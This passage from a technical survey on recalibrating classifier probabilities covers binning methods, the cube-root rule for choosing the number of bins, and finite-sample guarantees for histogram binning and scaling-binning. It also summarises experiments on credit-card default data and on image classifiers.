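A bin's output is the average of its labels. If the true average frequency in the bin is $p$, this output varies around $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/(n/B)$. The average of $p(1-p)$ over all values from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so sampling adds about $B/(6n)$ to the Brier score. Merging adds to it too, because all the cases in a bin get the same output although their true frequencies differ. A quantity spread evenly over a range of width $1/B$ has variance $1/(12B^2)$. The total added to the Brier score is therefore about

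$$\frac{B}{6n} + \frac{1}{12B^2}$$

The derivative with respect to $B$ is $1/(6n) - 1/(6B^3)$, which is zero when $B = n^{1/3}$. The total is then $0.25\,n^{-2/3}$. For 1,000 recalibration examples the best number of bins is ten:

| Bins | Labels per bin | Added by sampling | Added by merging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.0008 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0017 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
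| 20 | 50 | 0.0033 | 0.0002 | 0.0035 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.0083 | under 0.0001 | 0.0084 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0167 | under 0.0001 | 0.0167 |

Predicting every true frequency exactly would give a Brier score of 0.167. Ten bins make the score 1.5 percent worse, and a hundred make it 10 percent worse. The exact number of bins matters little near the minimum, since any number from 7 to 15 gives a total within 15 percent of the best.

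Merging scores into bins raises the refinement error, and sampling error raises the calibration error as long as the bins have different outputs. With ten labels per bin, only eleven outputs are possible, so many of the hundred bins share an output. Part of the sampling error then counts as refinement error, but the sum of calibration and refinement error stays the same. Berta and colleagues argue for judging a recalibration map by how much it reduces calibration error while preserving refinement, and this sum reflects both.

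A model that separates the cases less well needs fewer bins. If the true frequencies are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, merging adds only $0.04/(12B^2)$ because the bins are narrower. Sampling then adds about $0.247B/n$, because labels vary most when the frequency is near 0.5. With 1,000 examples, the best number of bins is three.

### How general is the cube root?

*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) derives the same cube root for a much wider class of distributions. It assumes that the scores are continuous, that the true frequency never falls as the score rises, and that between any two scores the true frequency rises by at most $K$ times the share of cases that lie between them. In the evenly spread example, $K$ is 1.

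Under these assumptions, the calibration part of the added Brier score is at most of order $B/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the merging part is at most $8K^2/B^2$. The two bounds balance when $B$ is proportional to $n^{1/3}$. Their sum then shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$, so halving it takes about 2.8 times as much data.

The theory supports the growth rate but not a specific number of bins, because its constants are loose. For 1,000 examples, ten bins, $K = 1$ and 90 percent confidence, the two bounds add up to 0.114, compared with an average of 0.0025 in the evenly spread example.

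Without the steepness assumption, Sun and colleagues can bound the merging part only by $2/B$. Suppose the true frequency jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at a score in the middle of a bin. That bin holds a share $1/B$ of the cases, and every output in it is off by 0.3, so merging adds $0.09/B$. Sampling adds about $0.16B/n$. The number of bins that minimizes the total now grows as the square root of $n$, and is about 24 for 1,000 examples. If the frequency alternates quickly between high and low values, no practical number of bins preserves the differences.

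Sun and colleagues tested the predicted rates in a simulation where the scores were normally distributed with mean 2 for positives and −2 for negatives, and a standard deviation of 1. The model's probability at score $x$ was $\sigma(x)$, but the correct probability was $\sigma(4x)$. The calibration part grew as $B^{0.93}/n^{0.97}$ and the merging part shrank as $B^{-1.75}$, close to the predicted $B/n$ and $B^{-2}$. Binning is not the best method for these data, since Platt scaling with a slope of 4 would be exactly right.

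Measuring calibration error involves a similar trade-off. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that if miscalibration changes gradually with the score, a binned ECE from $M$ equal-width bins differs from the true ECE by an amount of order $1/M + \sqrt{M/n}$. This error is again smallest when $M$ is proportional to $n^{1/3}$.

Extra bins do less harm in the simpler task of detecting whether a model is miscalibrated. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives the signal-to-noise ratio for small errors as about $n\varepsilon^2/\sqrt{2B}$, where $n$ is the number of test examples, $B$ is the number of bins and $\varepsilon$ is the binned ECE. With 1,000 test examples and a binned ECE of 0.1, the ratio falls from 2.2 with ten bins to 0.7 with a hundred. The ratio is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{B}$, whereas the number of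 samples needed to recalibrate to a given error grows in proportion to $B$.

### A guarantee for every distribution

The cube-root rule depends on how the true frequency varies with the score, which the user does not know. Theorem 3 of Gupta and Ramdas needs no such knowledge. It states that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the recalibration set, every output of histogram binning with uniform-mass bins is within $\varepsilon$ of its true frequency, where

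$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2B/\alpha)}{2\left(\lfloor n/B \rfloor - 1\right)}}$$

The brackets mean that $n/B$ is rounded down. The theorem requires at least two examples per bin. It also assumes continuous scores, but adding a tiny random number to each score breaks any ties and removes the need for this assumption.

The main difficulty in the proof is that the same examples set the bin edges and supply the averages. The edges are scores from the recalibration set, chosen without using the labels, but choosing them from the sample could still leave each bin with scores that don't represent the population in that range. Gupta and Ramdas rule this out by showing that, once we know the edges, the examples strictly between two neighbouring edges behave like independent draws from the population in that range. If the median score is 0.62, for instance, we know that half of the other scores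 are lower, but we learn nothing more about where below 0.62 they lie.

The labels between two edges are therefore independent, and the bin should output their average frequency in the population. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $m$ such labels differs from that frequency by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Every bin has at least $\lfloor n/B \rfloor - 1$ labels between its edges. Allowing each bin a failure probability of $\alpha/B$ gives the formula and keeps the chance that any of the $B$ bins fails to at most $\alpha$. If two bins have the same output, the gap for that output is a weighted average of their gaps, so it is also within $\varepsilon$.

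This version excludes the examples on the edges from the averages, which discards only $B-1$ labels. The original method of Zadrozny and Elkan includes them and has the same guarantee with $1/\lfloor n/B \rfloor$ added to $\varepsilon$.

A user who cares only about a typical new case, and not about every bin at once, needs only the $(\varepsilon, \alpha)$-calibration defined earlier. For this guarantee, Theorem 4 replaces $\log(2B/\alpha)$ with $\log(2/\alpha)$. It applies to a version of the method that also adds a negligible random number to each output so that no two bins have the same output. The theorem also bounds the calibration error, averaged over recalibration sets, by $\sqrt{B/(2n)}$, apart from the negligible random amount. The table gives all three bounds at $\alpha = 0.1$, with the added Brier score from the evenly spread example in the last column.

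| Examples | Bins | $\varepsilon$ for every output | $\varepsilon$ for a typical case | Bound on average calibration error | Added Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.108 | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.0042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.164 | 0.123 | 0.071 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.650 | 0.408 | 0.224 | 0.0167 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.0012 |
| 20,000 | 22 | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.023 | 0.0004 |

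With 1,000 examples and 100 bins, the bound of 0.65 for every output is useless, since always predicting 0.5 does better.

Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 examples, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, and call the choice subjective. Their numbers are lower than the cube roots of the sample sizes, which are about 10, 17 and 27, because they put more weight on a tight bound for every bin. In the evenly spread example, going from ten bins to five with 1,000 examples lowers $\varepsilon$ from 0.164 to 0.108 but raises the added Brier score from 0.0025 to 0.0042. The bound alone cannot determine the best number of bins, because it leaves out refinement error and so is always tighter with fewer bins. With a single bin, 150 examples are enough for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, but every case gets the same probability.

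Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible labels, those with a frequency of 0.5. An earlier bound from Gupta and colleagues uses the variance that the labels in each bin actually show, $\hat V_b$. For bins fixed in advance with $N_b$ labels each, all outputs are within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b\log(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}} + \frac{3\log(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}$$

of their true frequencies with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With ten bins of 500 labels and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 0.049 for a bin where 1 percent of the labels are positive and 0.110 for one where half are. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.073 for both. The variance-based bound is therefore better for bins where the model is rightly confident. Both bounds become weak for bins with few labels, which equal-width binning often produces.

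### What splitting the data costs

Before 2021, the proofs relied on splitting the recalibration set to avoid reusing data. One part set the bin edges and the other supplied the averages. Gupta and colleagues proved a distribution-free guarantee for this version in 2020. Gupta and Ramdas calculated how many examples it needed with ten bins to achieve (0.1, 0.1)-calibration, meaning that a new case's output is within 0.1 of its true frequency with probability 0.9.

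The older proof, which splits the data, would require about 17,500 examples, roughly 8,000 for the bin edges and 9,500 for the averages. This estimate assumes that a tighter analysis could reduce one of the proof's constants to 100. The published proof needs a constant of at least 2,000, which would raise the requirement for the edges alone to about 166,000 examples. Theorem 4 doesn't split the data and requires about 1,500 examples in total.

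They then compared the two versions at predicting defaults, using records of 30,000 credit-card customers. They trained a logistic regression on 10,000 customers and applied Platt scaling using another 5,000. From the remaining 15,000, they drew recalibration sets of various sizes and test sets of 5,000, repeating the draw 100 times for each size.

| Ten bins, (0.1, 0.1)-calibration | Examples required by theory | Examples needed in the experiment |
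|---|---|---|
| Separate data for edges and averages | 17,500 | about 1,000 |
| Same data for both | about 1,500 | about 500 |

Splitting roughly doubled the data needed in practice, as expected, since only half of the labels went into the averages. With 1,000 recalibration examples, the outputs were within 0.05 of the measured frequency for about 79 percent of test cases without splitting and 63 percent with it. The number of examples required in theory was also much closer to the experimental result without splitting, at three times as many rather than the more than seventeen times as many with splitting.

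Guaranteeing that all outputs are within 0.1 at once is harder, but 2,900 examples are enough for the original method. This stricter requirement matters in the credit data, where equal-width bins and isotonic regression did well for typical cases but poorly on their worst outputs, because some of their bins held very few examples.

With larger recalibration sets, the guarantee almost matched the measured performance. At 7,000 examples, performance fell slightly below the theoretical minimum, which Gupta and Ramdas attribute to noise in the test frequencies. The guarantee does not depend on the model, but this test used one dataset and a simple base model, so the gap between theory and practice could be larger elsewhere.

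### Changed populations, unreliable labels and dependent pixels

The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent, correctly labeled and drawn from the population where the model will be used. Several extensions relax these assumptions, but they usually need more data or other assumptions.

If the mix of inputs changes but the true frequency at each input doesn't, one can weight each recalibration example by how much more common its input is in the new population. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound for this method when the weights are known. The bound grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible weights. If the weights range from 0.5 to 2, that ratio is 4, so the bound is 16 times as wide, and offsetting the increase would take 256 times as much data.

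A change in the proportion of positives can be much easier to correct. In one simulation, Sun and colleagues had 1,000 labelled examples from a population that was half positive and 100 from a new population that was 10 percent positive. Binning on the 100 new examples alone allowed only about five bins and added 0.051 to the Brier score, almost all of it from merging different outputs into the same bin. Binning on the old examples added 0.019, mostly because the outputs were too high for the new population.

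The alternative kept the bins from the old data and used the new labels only to estimate the share of positives. It then adjusted each output with Bayes' rule. With these shares, an output of 0.5 becomes 0.1 and 0.9 becomes 0.5. The combined method added only 0.0034.

Unlike sampling error, the bias from incorrect labels doesn't shrink as a bin gets more labels. Hanada and Futami correct for annotators whose error rates don't depend on the score once the true label is known, and they prove a calibration guarantee for histogram binning with the corrected labels. Suppose an annotator marks 10 percent of true negatives and 80 percent of true positives as positive. If 45 percent of the labels in a bin are positive, the corrected frequency is (0.45 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5. Dividing by 0.7 also magnifies the sampling error, so this bin needs about twice as many labels as it would with a perfect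 annotator. When the error rates are unknown, one has to estimate them from several annotators' answers, which adds more error.

Image segmentation violates the independence assumption. A segmentation model gives every pixel a probability, for example of belonging to a tumour. Neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label, so fifty images can supply millions of pixels but far fewer independent labels.

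*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one that accounts for this dependence. For each pixel, the new inequality adds 1, for the pixel's influence on itself, to its influence on the later pixels in its bin. For small errors, the bound on the variance of a bin's average grows with the square of this total. If the total were 10 for every pixel, a bin with 300,000 pixels would give about as tight a bound as 3,000 independent labels, which is still plenty for a useful bound.

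The method uses separate images to set the bin edges and to compute the bin averages. In tests on nine datasets, the results were consistent with the new bound, while a bound that treated the pixels as independent was too optimistic. Increasing the number of bins made calibration slightly worse, as expected with fewer pixels in each. But the bound is not a complete guarantee in practice, because one has to estimate the influence between pixels with another fitted model. The proof also assumes that once a pixel's own bin is known, the bins of the other pixels provide no further information about its label. According to the paper, this assumption may be too strong in some settings.

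### A loss that more data does not remove

A fixed set of bins can leave an error that no amount of recalibration data removes. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, ask how much recalibration can harm a model whose predictions are already exactly right. They choose the bins using only the training data, then average the outcomes in each bin. Their upper bound on the added squared error does not shrink to zero as the recalibration set grows.

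The bound can be tight with a single bin. The bin's output approaches the overall average, so the added error approaches the variance of the true frequencies. In the evenly spread example, this variance is 1/12, or about 0.083, which equals the merging term $1/(12B^2)$ with $B = 1$.

With more bins, the permanent loss can be much smaller than their bound suggests. In the evenly spread example, it is 0.0008 with ten bins. The loss shrinks to zero only if the number of bins grows with the data. With a million examples, ten bins would still add about 0.0008 to the Brier score, while a hundred bins (the cube root of a million) would add only 0.000025.

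Isotonic regression chooses its bins from the recalibration data, so their number can grow without the user setting it. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel prove that its added error shrinks to zero in the same setting. Their proofs assume noise that doesn't vary with the prediction. Yes-or-no labels don't meet this assumption, although the single-bin example applies to them too. They also cite earlier results suggesting that the number of bins in isotonic regression grows at roughly the cube root of $n$, which is also the best rate for uniform-mass bins when the true frequency rises smoothly.

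## How does scaling-binning work, and what does it guarantee?

Scaling-binning fits a curve to the recalibration data, sorts the curve's outputs into bins, and gives every case in a bin the curve's average value there. It uses labels only to fit the curve, so it can have many bins without needing many labels in each. With enough data, its calibration error is at most slightly higher than that of the best curve in the chosen family. This guarantee is weak if every curve in the family fits badly, but the large error can then be detected on a test set.

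### The algorithm

Kumar and colleagues split the recalibration set into three parts and use one for each step:

1. Fit a curve $g$ from a family such as the sigmoids, by minimising the squared difference between $g(z)$ and the label.
2. Compute $g(z)$ for each example in the second part, and choose bin edges so that each of the $B$ bins holds the same number of these values.
3. Compute $g(z)$ for each example in the third part, and record the average value in each bin.

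A new case with score $z$ gets the average recorded for the bin that contains $g(z)$.

Steps 2 and 3 don't use labels, so they can use unlabelled examples. A sigmoid with a positive slope keeps the scores in order, so uniform-mass bins of its outputs hold the same examples as uniform-mass bins of the original scores. If both methods use the same data, scaling-binning and histogram binning therefore differ only in what they average, as Gupta and Ramdas point out.

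The twelve recalibration examples from the first section show how close the results can be. A sigmoid fitted to their logits by log-loss has a slope of 0.59 and an intercept of −0.67. Using the same twelve examples for all three steps gives:

| Bin | Labels | Curve values | Histogram binning | Scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest four | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.11, 0.16, 0.24, 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
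| Middle four | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.41, 0.46, 0.57, 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Highest four | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.67, 0.72, 0.80, 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

If the example with a score of 0.62 had been negative instead of positive, histogram binning's middle output would drop from 0.50 to 0.25, and its other outputs would stay the same. Scaling-binning's outputs would become 0.12, 0.40 and 0.73. The curve spreads the effect of a single label over all three bins, and each output moves by less than 0.125.

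### Why it needs fewer labels

With 1,000 examples and ten bins, each bin holds 100 examples. An average of 100 labels has a standard error of up to 0.05. If the curve's values in a bin are spread evenly over a range 0.1 wide, their standard deviation is 0.029, and an average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.003. Matching that precision by averaging labels could take 30,000 examples per bin.

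This comparison leaves out the error in the curve itself, which is usually much larger than 0.003. Let $v$ be the average variance of a label given its score, which is at most 0.25. Each number estimated from the data adds about $v/n$ to the average squared error. A fitted sigmoid has two parameters, so its average squared error is roughly $2v/n$ if the true curve is a sigmoid. Histogram binning estimates $B$ averages, so its outputs have an average squared sampling error of roughly $Bv/n$.

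With 1,000 examples and $v = 0.25$, the sigmoid's squared error is about 0.0005, regardless of how many bins are used afterward. The squared error of histogram binning is about 0.0025 with ten bins and 0.025 with a hundred. The root-mean-square errors are therefore about 0.02 for the sigmoid and, for histogram binning, 0.05 with ten bins and 0.16 with a hundred.

Scaling-binning has lower variance than histogram binning because it fits a curve first, but Platt scaling has the same advantage. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Kumar and colleagues therefore objected to calling the new method "variance-reduced". Compared with Platt scaling, the main benefit of the binning step is that the final model has few enough distinct outputs that its calibration error can be measured on a test set.

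### The guarantee

Let $\hat g_B$ be the finished map and $\mathcal{G}$ the family of curves. Theorem 4.1 of Kumar and colleagues states that with at least

$$n \ge c\left(B\log B + \frac{\log B}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

recalibration examples, scaling-binning satisfies

$$\mathrm{CE}(\hat g_B)^2 \le 2\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}} \mathrm{CE}(g)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The family must have a fixed number of parameters, and all its curves must be injective. The theorem also needs standard regularity conditions. A small change in the parameters must change the curve only a little, the expected loss must be smooth with a single minimum, and the fitted parameters must converge to that minimum as the data grow.

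If the best curve has no calibration error, scaling-binning needs about $B + 1/\varepsilon^2$ examples to bring its own error down to $\varepsilon$, apart from constants and logarithms. Histogram binning needs about $B/\varepsilon^2$. For a calibration error of 0.02, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 2,500:

| Bins | Scaling-binning, $B + 1/\varepsilon^2$ | Histogram binning, $B/\varepsilon^2$ |
|---|---|---|
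| 10 | 2,510 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 2,600 | 250,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,500 | 2,500,000 |

These numbers show how the requirements grow and are not recommended sample sizes. The constant $c$ depends on $\delta$, the family and the data distribution, so a user cannot calculate it. Kumar and colleagues list finding a version with explicit constants as an open problem.

### How the three steps combine

The proof bounds the error that each step adds. For the curve fit, Lemma D.3 from the section on Platt scaling's guarantees shows that about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough to bring the squared calibration error within a small fraction of $\varepsilon^2$ of the lowest error any curve in the family achieves.

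Lemma 4.3 shows that bin edges chosen to give each bin an equal share of the sample also give each bin a roughly equal share of the population. With $B$ bins and at least $cB\log(B/\delta)$ examples, every bin contains between $1/(2B)$ and $2/B$ of the population, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For ten bins, that is between 5 and 20 percent each. The guarantees for measuring calibration error assume this lower limit, which equal-width bins don't ensure.

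The bin edges depend on the sample, so the lemma has to cover every interval that could become a bin. The proof divides the range of outputs into $10B$ small intervals, each holding $1/(10B)$ of the population. With enough data, the share of the sample in every small interval is within $1/(100B)$ of its true share. Any possible bin consists of consecutive whole small intervals and at most two partial ones at its ends, so its sample share must also be close to its true share. According to Kumar and colleagues, more standard arguments would have required about $B^2$ examples instead of $B$.

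The averaging step is the main part of the proof. Let bin $j$ have width $w_j$ and probability $p_j$, and let the third part of the data contain $n_3$ examples, so that about $p_j n_3$ of them fall in the bin. A quantity confined to an interval of width $w_j$ has a variance of at most $w_j^2/4$, so the recorded average has a squared error of at most about $w_j^2/(4p_jn_3)$. Weighting each bin by its probability gives a total of

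$$\sum_{j=1}^{B} p_j\,\frac{w_j^2}{4p_j n_3} = \frac{1}{4n_3}\sum_{j=1}^{B} w_j^2 \le \frac{1}{4n_3}$$

The last inequality holds because the widths add up to 1 and each is at most 1. Averaging labels instead raises the variance bound for each bin from $w_j^2/4$ to $1/4$, because labels can be 0 or 1 in every bin, and the total bound becomes $B/(4n_3)$.

Kumar and colleagues call it perhaps surprising that about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough to estimate $B$ averages. A few bins may be wide and have imprecise averages, but the widths add up to 1, so when there are many bins, most must be narrow. Lemma D.2 turns this calculation into a bound that holds with high probability, with an extra factor of $\log(B/\delta)$.

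The last part of the proof joins these results. If each bin's output were the curve's exact population average, binning could not raise the calibration error, by the inequality that also makes binned calibration error a lower bound. The recorded averages differ slightly from the exact ones, and by the triangle inequality the calibration error rises by at most the root-mean-square difference. Together, the steps give

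$$\mathrm{CE}(\hat g_B) \le \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\mathrm{CE}(g) + \varepsilon$$

The factor of 2 in the theorem appears only because Kumar and colleagues state the result in squared errors. If the best curve has a calibration error of 0.05, then even with unlimited data the squared version bounds the error at 0.071, while the unsquared version bounds it at 0.05.

### What binning costs in accuracy

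Binning merges scores, so it raises the refinement error. Proposition D.4 limits the damage. If $n$ is at least of order $B$, ignoring logarithms, the Brier score of scaling-binning exceeds that of its own curve by at most a constant times $1/B$. (The published statement has the condition on $n$ and $B$ the wrong way round, but the proof uses it in this form.)

Moving a prediction by $d$ changes its squared error by at most $2|d|$. Binning moves each prediction by at most the width of its bin. The widths add up to 1 and each bin has probability at most $2/B$, so the average move is at most $2/B$ and the Brier score rises by at most $4/B$. Errors in the recorded averages add a term of order $1/\sqrt{nB}$, which is no larger than order $1/B$ under the condition on $n$.

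With ten bins, the bound $4/B$ is 0.4, which is useless because always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. The actual loss is usually far smaller. In the evenly spread example from the previous section, it is about 0.0008 if the curve matches the true frequencies. The loss is of order $1/B$ when the curve rises steeply inside one bin, as in that section's jump from 0.2 to 0.8.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that a compromise between the two kinds of bins might do better, but they leave it for future work. The compromise would keep the bins as close to equal width as possible while making sure each one holds plenty of examples.

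### Tests with a known true curve

Kumar and colleagues first checked the predicted rates on artificial data. They drew scores uniformly from 0 to 1 and set the true frequency to a sigmoid of the score's logit, with a slope of 2 and an intercept of 1. Scaling-binning fitted a sigmoid of the same form, so the true curve was among those it could fit. They repeated each setting 1,000 times.

| Change | Squared error of histogram binning | Squared error of scaling-binning |
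|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 to 2,000 examples, with ten bins | fell by a factor of 2.00 | fell by a factor of 1.98 |
| From 5 to 20 bins, with 2,000 examples | rose by a factor of 3.71 | fell by 2 percent, with a margin of error of 7 points |

Both results are close to the theory, which predicts that doubling the data halves either method's squared error and that quadrupling the number of bins roughly quadruples histogram binning's squared error. Scaling-binning's squared error stayed between 0.00013 and 0.00015 as the number of bins varied. That is about what the error in two fitted parameters would produce alone, so the averaging step added very little.

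### Tests on image classifiers

The true curve is unknown for a real network, so experiments on image classifiers also test whether a sigmoid fits well enough. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated VGG16 networks with 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, they recalibrated each of the ten classes separately. With 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35 percent lower per-class calibration error than histogram binning.

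Kumar and colleagues also recalibrated the probability of the predicted class alone. On ImageNet, histogram binning and scaling-binning had similar errors with one or five bins. Scaling-binning did better from ten bins upwards, and with 100 bins its top-label error was nearly five times lower. On CIFAR-10, histogram binning had the lower top-label error with few bins, and scaling-binning did better only with more than about 30. They advise trying both methods when the number of bins is small.

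The plots behind these comparisons show the squared calibration error. If the quoted ratios are also for the squared error, the calibration error itself was 19 percent lower on CIFAR-10 and about 2.2 times lower on ImageNet.

Using a hundred bins also puts histogram binning at a disadvantage, since the cube-root rule suggests about ten for 1,000 examples. A fairer comparison lets each method use the number of bins that suits it. Among CIFAR-10 models with a calibration error of at most 2 percent, the best Brier score from scaling-binning was 9 percent lower than the best from histogram binning, because scaling-binning could use more bins without exceeding that limit.

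A rough calculation helps explain the different results for top-label calibration. Let $r$ be the calibration error that scaling-binning would still have with unlimited data because a sigmoid has the wrong shape. Its squared error is then about $r^2 + 2v/n$, compared with $Bv/n$ for histogram binning. The two are equal when

$$B = 2 + \frac{n r^2}{v}$$

Histogram binning does better with fewer bins than this, and scaling-binning does better with more. Given the two networks' accuracies, $v$ is at most 0.064 on CIFAR-10 but could be as high as 0.23 on ImageNet. With 1,000 examples and ten bins, histogram binning does better on CIFAR-10 if $r$ is above about 0.023, but on ImageNet $r$ might have to be above 0.043. Kumar and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the CIFAR-10 network is so accurate that recalibration can improve little.

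The formula also implies that histogram binning catches up as the data grow, because its sampling error shrinks towards zero while $r$ stays the same. With $r = 0.02$ and $v = 0.1$, the break-even point is 6 bins for 1,000 examples and 42 for 10,000. Gupta and Ramdas saw this pattern on their credit-card data, where scaling-binning was among the best methods with 1,000 examples but fell behind histogram binning with 7,000.

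### How the experiments differ from the theory

In the image experiments, Kumar and colleagues drew the 1,000 recalibration examples, with replacement, from the same images they used for evaluation. They treated the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images or the 50,000 ImageNet images as the entire population, drew a fresh recalibration set 100 times, and averaged the results. They had also tried splitting CIFAR-10 once into 1,000 images for recalibration and 9,000 for evaluation, but the results depended heavily on which 1,000 images they used.

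Evaluating a method on its recalibration data normally makes it look better calibrated than it is. Here, at most a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images and a fiftieth of the ImageNet images were used for both recalibration and evaluation, and this overlap probably doesn't favour scaling-binning. When a fixed set of images is the whole population, chance patterns in its labels count as true frequencies. Histogram binning can partly fit these patterns from the sample, but a sigmoid mostly cannot.

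The experiments also used all 1,000 examples for every step, although the theorem assumes the data is split into three separate parts. Kumar and colleagues report that reusing the data worked better for both methods, and they leave the justification for future work. Gupta and Ramdas later proved that histogram binning can reuse its data, but their proof doesn't cover scaling-binning, whose outputs are averages of curve values.

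### How it can be better calibrated than its own curve

Binning can lower a curve's calibration error. Kumar and colleagues constructed an example with scores spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75, where the true frequency at each score was a sigmoid's value randomly raised or lowered by 0.02. With 3,000 examples and ten bins, the fitted sigmoid without binning had 5.2 times the squared calibration error of scaling-binning.

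Even the ideal sigmoid is off by 0.02 at every score, so its squared calibration error is 0.0004. Within a bin, the errors of +0.02 and −0.02 cancel, so the bin's average is almost exactly right. Errors in the fitted sigmoid's two parameters add about 0.0001 to the squared error, and averaging removes little of that. The squared error should therefore drop from about 0.0005 to about 0.0001, which is consistent with the measured factor.

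Binning turned the cancelled error into refinement error, so the predictions did not get better. The sigmoid missed a difference of 0.04 between cases with higher and lower true frequencies. The binned model still misses that difference, but it no longer counts as miscalibration because the cases share an output. Binning also removes the differences between the curve's values within each bin. If this experiment used the same slope and intercept as the earlier ones, that loss adds about 0.0005 to the Brier score. The binned model is better calibrated than the sigmoid but has a slightly worse Brier score.

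Kumar and colleagues present this as an illustration and acknowledge that in other cases the fitted curve is better calibrated than its binned version. If the curve is exactly right, for example, binning can only add the small error in the recorded averages.

### When the curve has the wrong shape

In the three-score example, no curve in the family fits. With three bins, each bin contains a single score, so averaging the curve's values changes nothing. Scaling-binning's calibration error therefore stays at 0.283, the same as Platt scaling's, however much data one collects, while histogram binning's error tends to 0 with the same bins. The theorem still holds, but its bound on the squared calibration error allows an error of up to 0.40.

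Using fewer bins would lower the calibration error, because errors cancel within a bin, but it wouldn't make the model more useful.

Gupta and colleagues object more generally that Theorem 4.1 compares scaling-binning with the best curve in an injective family. Their impossibility result implies that on some distributions even that curve has a calibration error of almost 0.5. Theorem 4.1 then allows a squared calibration error of about 0.5, or a calibration error of about 0.71, which is worse than always predicting 0.5.

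The objection shows that the theorem's guarantee isn't useful for every distribution, but scaling-binning can still do well on the distributions the objection uses. In the huge population of coin-toss labels, a fitted sigmoid gives nearly every case a value close to 0.5. The true frequency in each of ten bins is also about 0.5, so scaling-binning is almost perfectly calibrated. The theorem's bound doesn't reflect this because the proof replaces the curve's binned calibration error with its full calibration error, which can be much larger.

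Leaving out that replacement gives a more informative bound. On any distribution with continuous outputs, once the bins are well balanced, the calibration error of scaling-binning is at most the binned calibration error of the fitted curve plus a small sampling term. This still doesn't guarantee good calibration, because the binned error can be large even on ordinary distributions, such as one where the frequency rises and then falls with the score.

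Gupta and colleagues nevertheless list scaling-binning among the methods that work well in practice, and they recommend some form of binning as the last step of recalibration. The distribution-free guarantee they cite for this advice applies to outputs that are averages of labels. Such a guarantee therefore requires both limiting the number of outputs and computing them from labels.

### Auditing the result

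Kumar and colleagues respond that a user can detect a badly fitting curve on a test set with the debiased estimator. In the three-score example, 1,000 test examples would give an estimated squared error of about 0.080, with a standard error of about 0.006, so the failure would be obvious. If the error is large, they suggest collecting more data or trying a different family of curves. In this example, more data would not help, but a more flexible family would, as would replacing the curve's averages with averages of labels.

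The audit needs additional labeled examples, but the total can still be smaller than for histogram binning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, measuring a calibration error of 0.02 with 100 bins takes about $\sqrt{B}/\varepsilon^2$, or 25,000, test examples. Adding the 2,600 for recalibration gives 27,600, compared with 250,000 for histogram binning with as many bins. However, the audit may find that the error is too large, whereas histogram binning's guarantee holds without an audit. A user can audit histogram binning in the same way, so measurable error is an advantage only over Platt scaling.

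Another approach is to include the curve's misfit in the guarantee. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) do this in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* for language models that state how confident they are in their answers. They want the confidence to be accurate within each group of similar questions and answers, not just on average. In one of their examples, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Answers in one half have a 65 percent chance of being right and those in the other half have a 95 percent chance, so the model is calibrated overall but not within either group.

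Manggala and colleagues group question-and-answer pairs by the similarity of their text and make separate bins for each group. Some groups have few labelled answers, and averages of those labels can be far off, so one version of their method fits a curve before binning so that information from one group can inform the estimates for others. The guarantee for this version holds for every distribution, but it includes a term for how far the fitted curve is from the truth, so a less accurate curve gives a looser guarantee.

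## Which method does better on real models?

Binning tends to do better in studies that measure only calibration error, but smooth curves such as Platt scaling do better in the largest study of overall prediction quality. Binning often leaves tabular models with a worse Brier score than they had before recalibration.

### Credit-card defaults

In their 2021 credit-card study, Gupta and Ramdas compared histogram binning with scaling-binning, isotonic regression and equal-width binning. Every method started from a logistic regression that already included Platt scaling, so the study does not test Platt scaling against binning. Histogram binning and scaling-binning used the same bins and differed only in what they averaged in each bin.

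The measure was the share of test customers whose output was within a given tolerance of the observed default frequency. With 3,000 recalibration examples, histogram binning and scaling-binning were about equal at tolerances above 0.05, but histogram binning did better at tighter ones. With 7,000 examples, histogram binning did better at every tolerance. With 1,000, scaling-binning did better, because its curve was based on the 15,000 examples used for the logistic regression and Platt scaling, while histogram binning had about 100 labels per bin. The result was much the same when Platt scaling and binning each had 1,000 examples and the other 14,000 were used to train the model.

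Measurement noise probably explains part of the poor results of isotonic regression and equal-width binning on their worst outputs. If only ten of the 5,000 test customers share an output, their observed default frequency has a standard error of up to 0.16, so even a correct output can be far from the observed frequency.

### Four image networks

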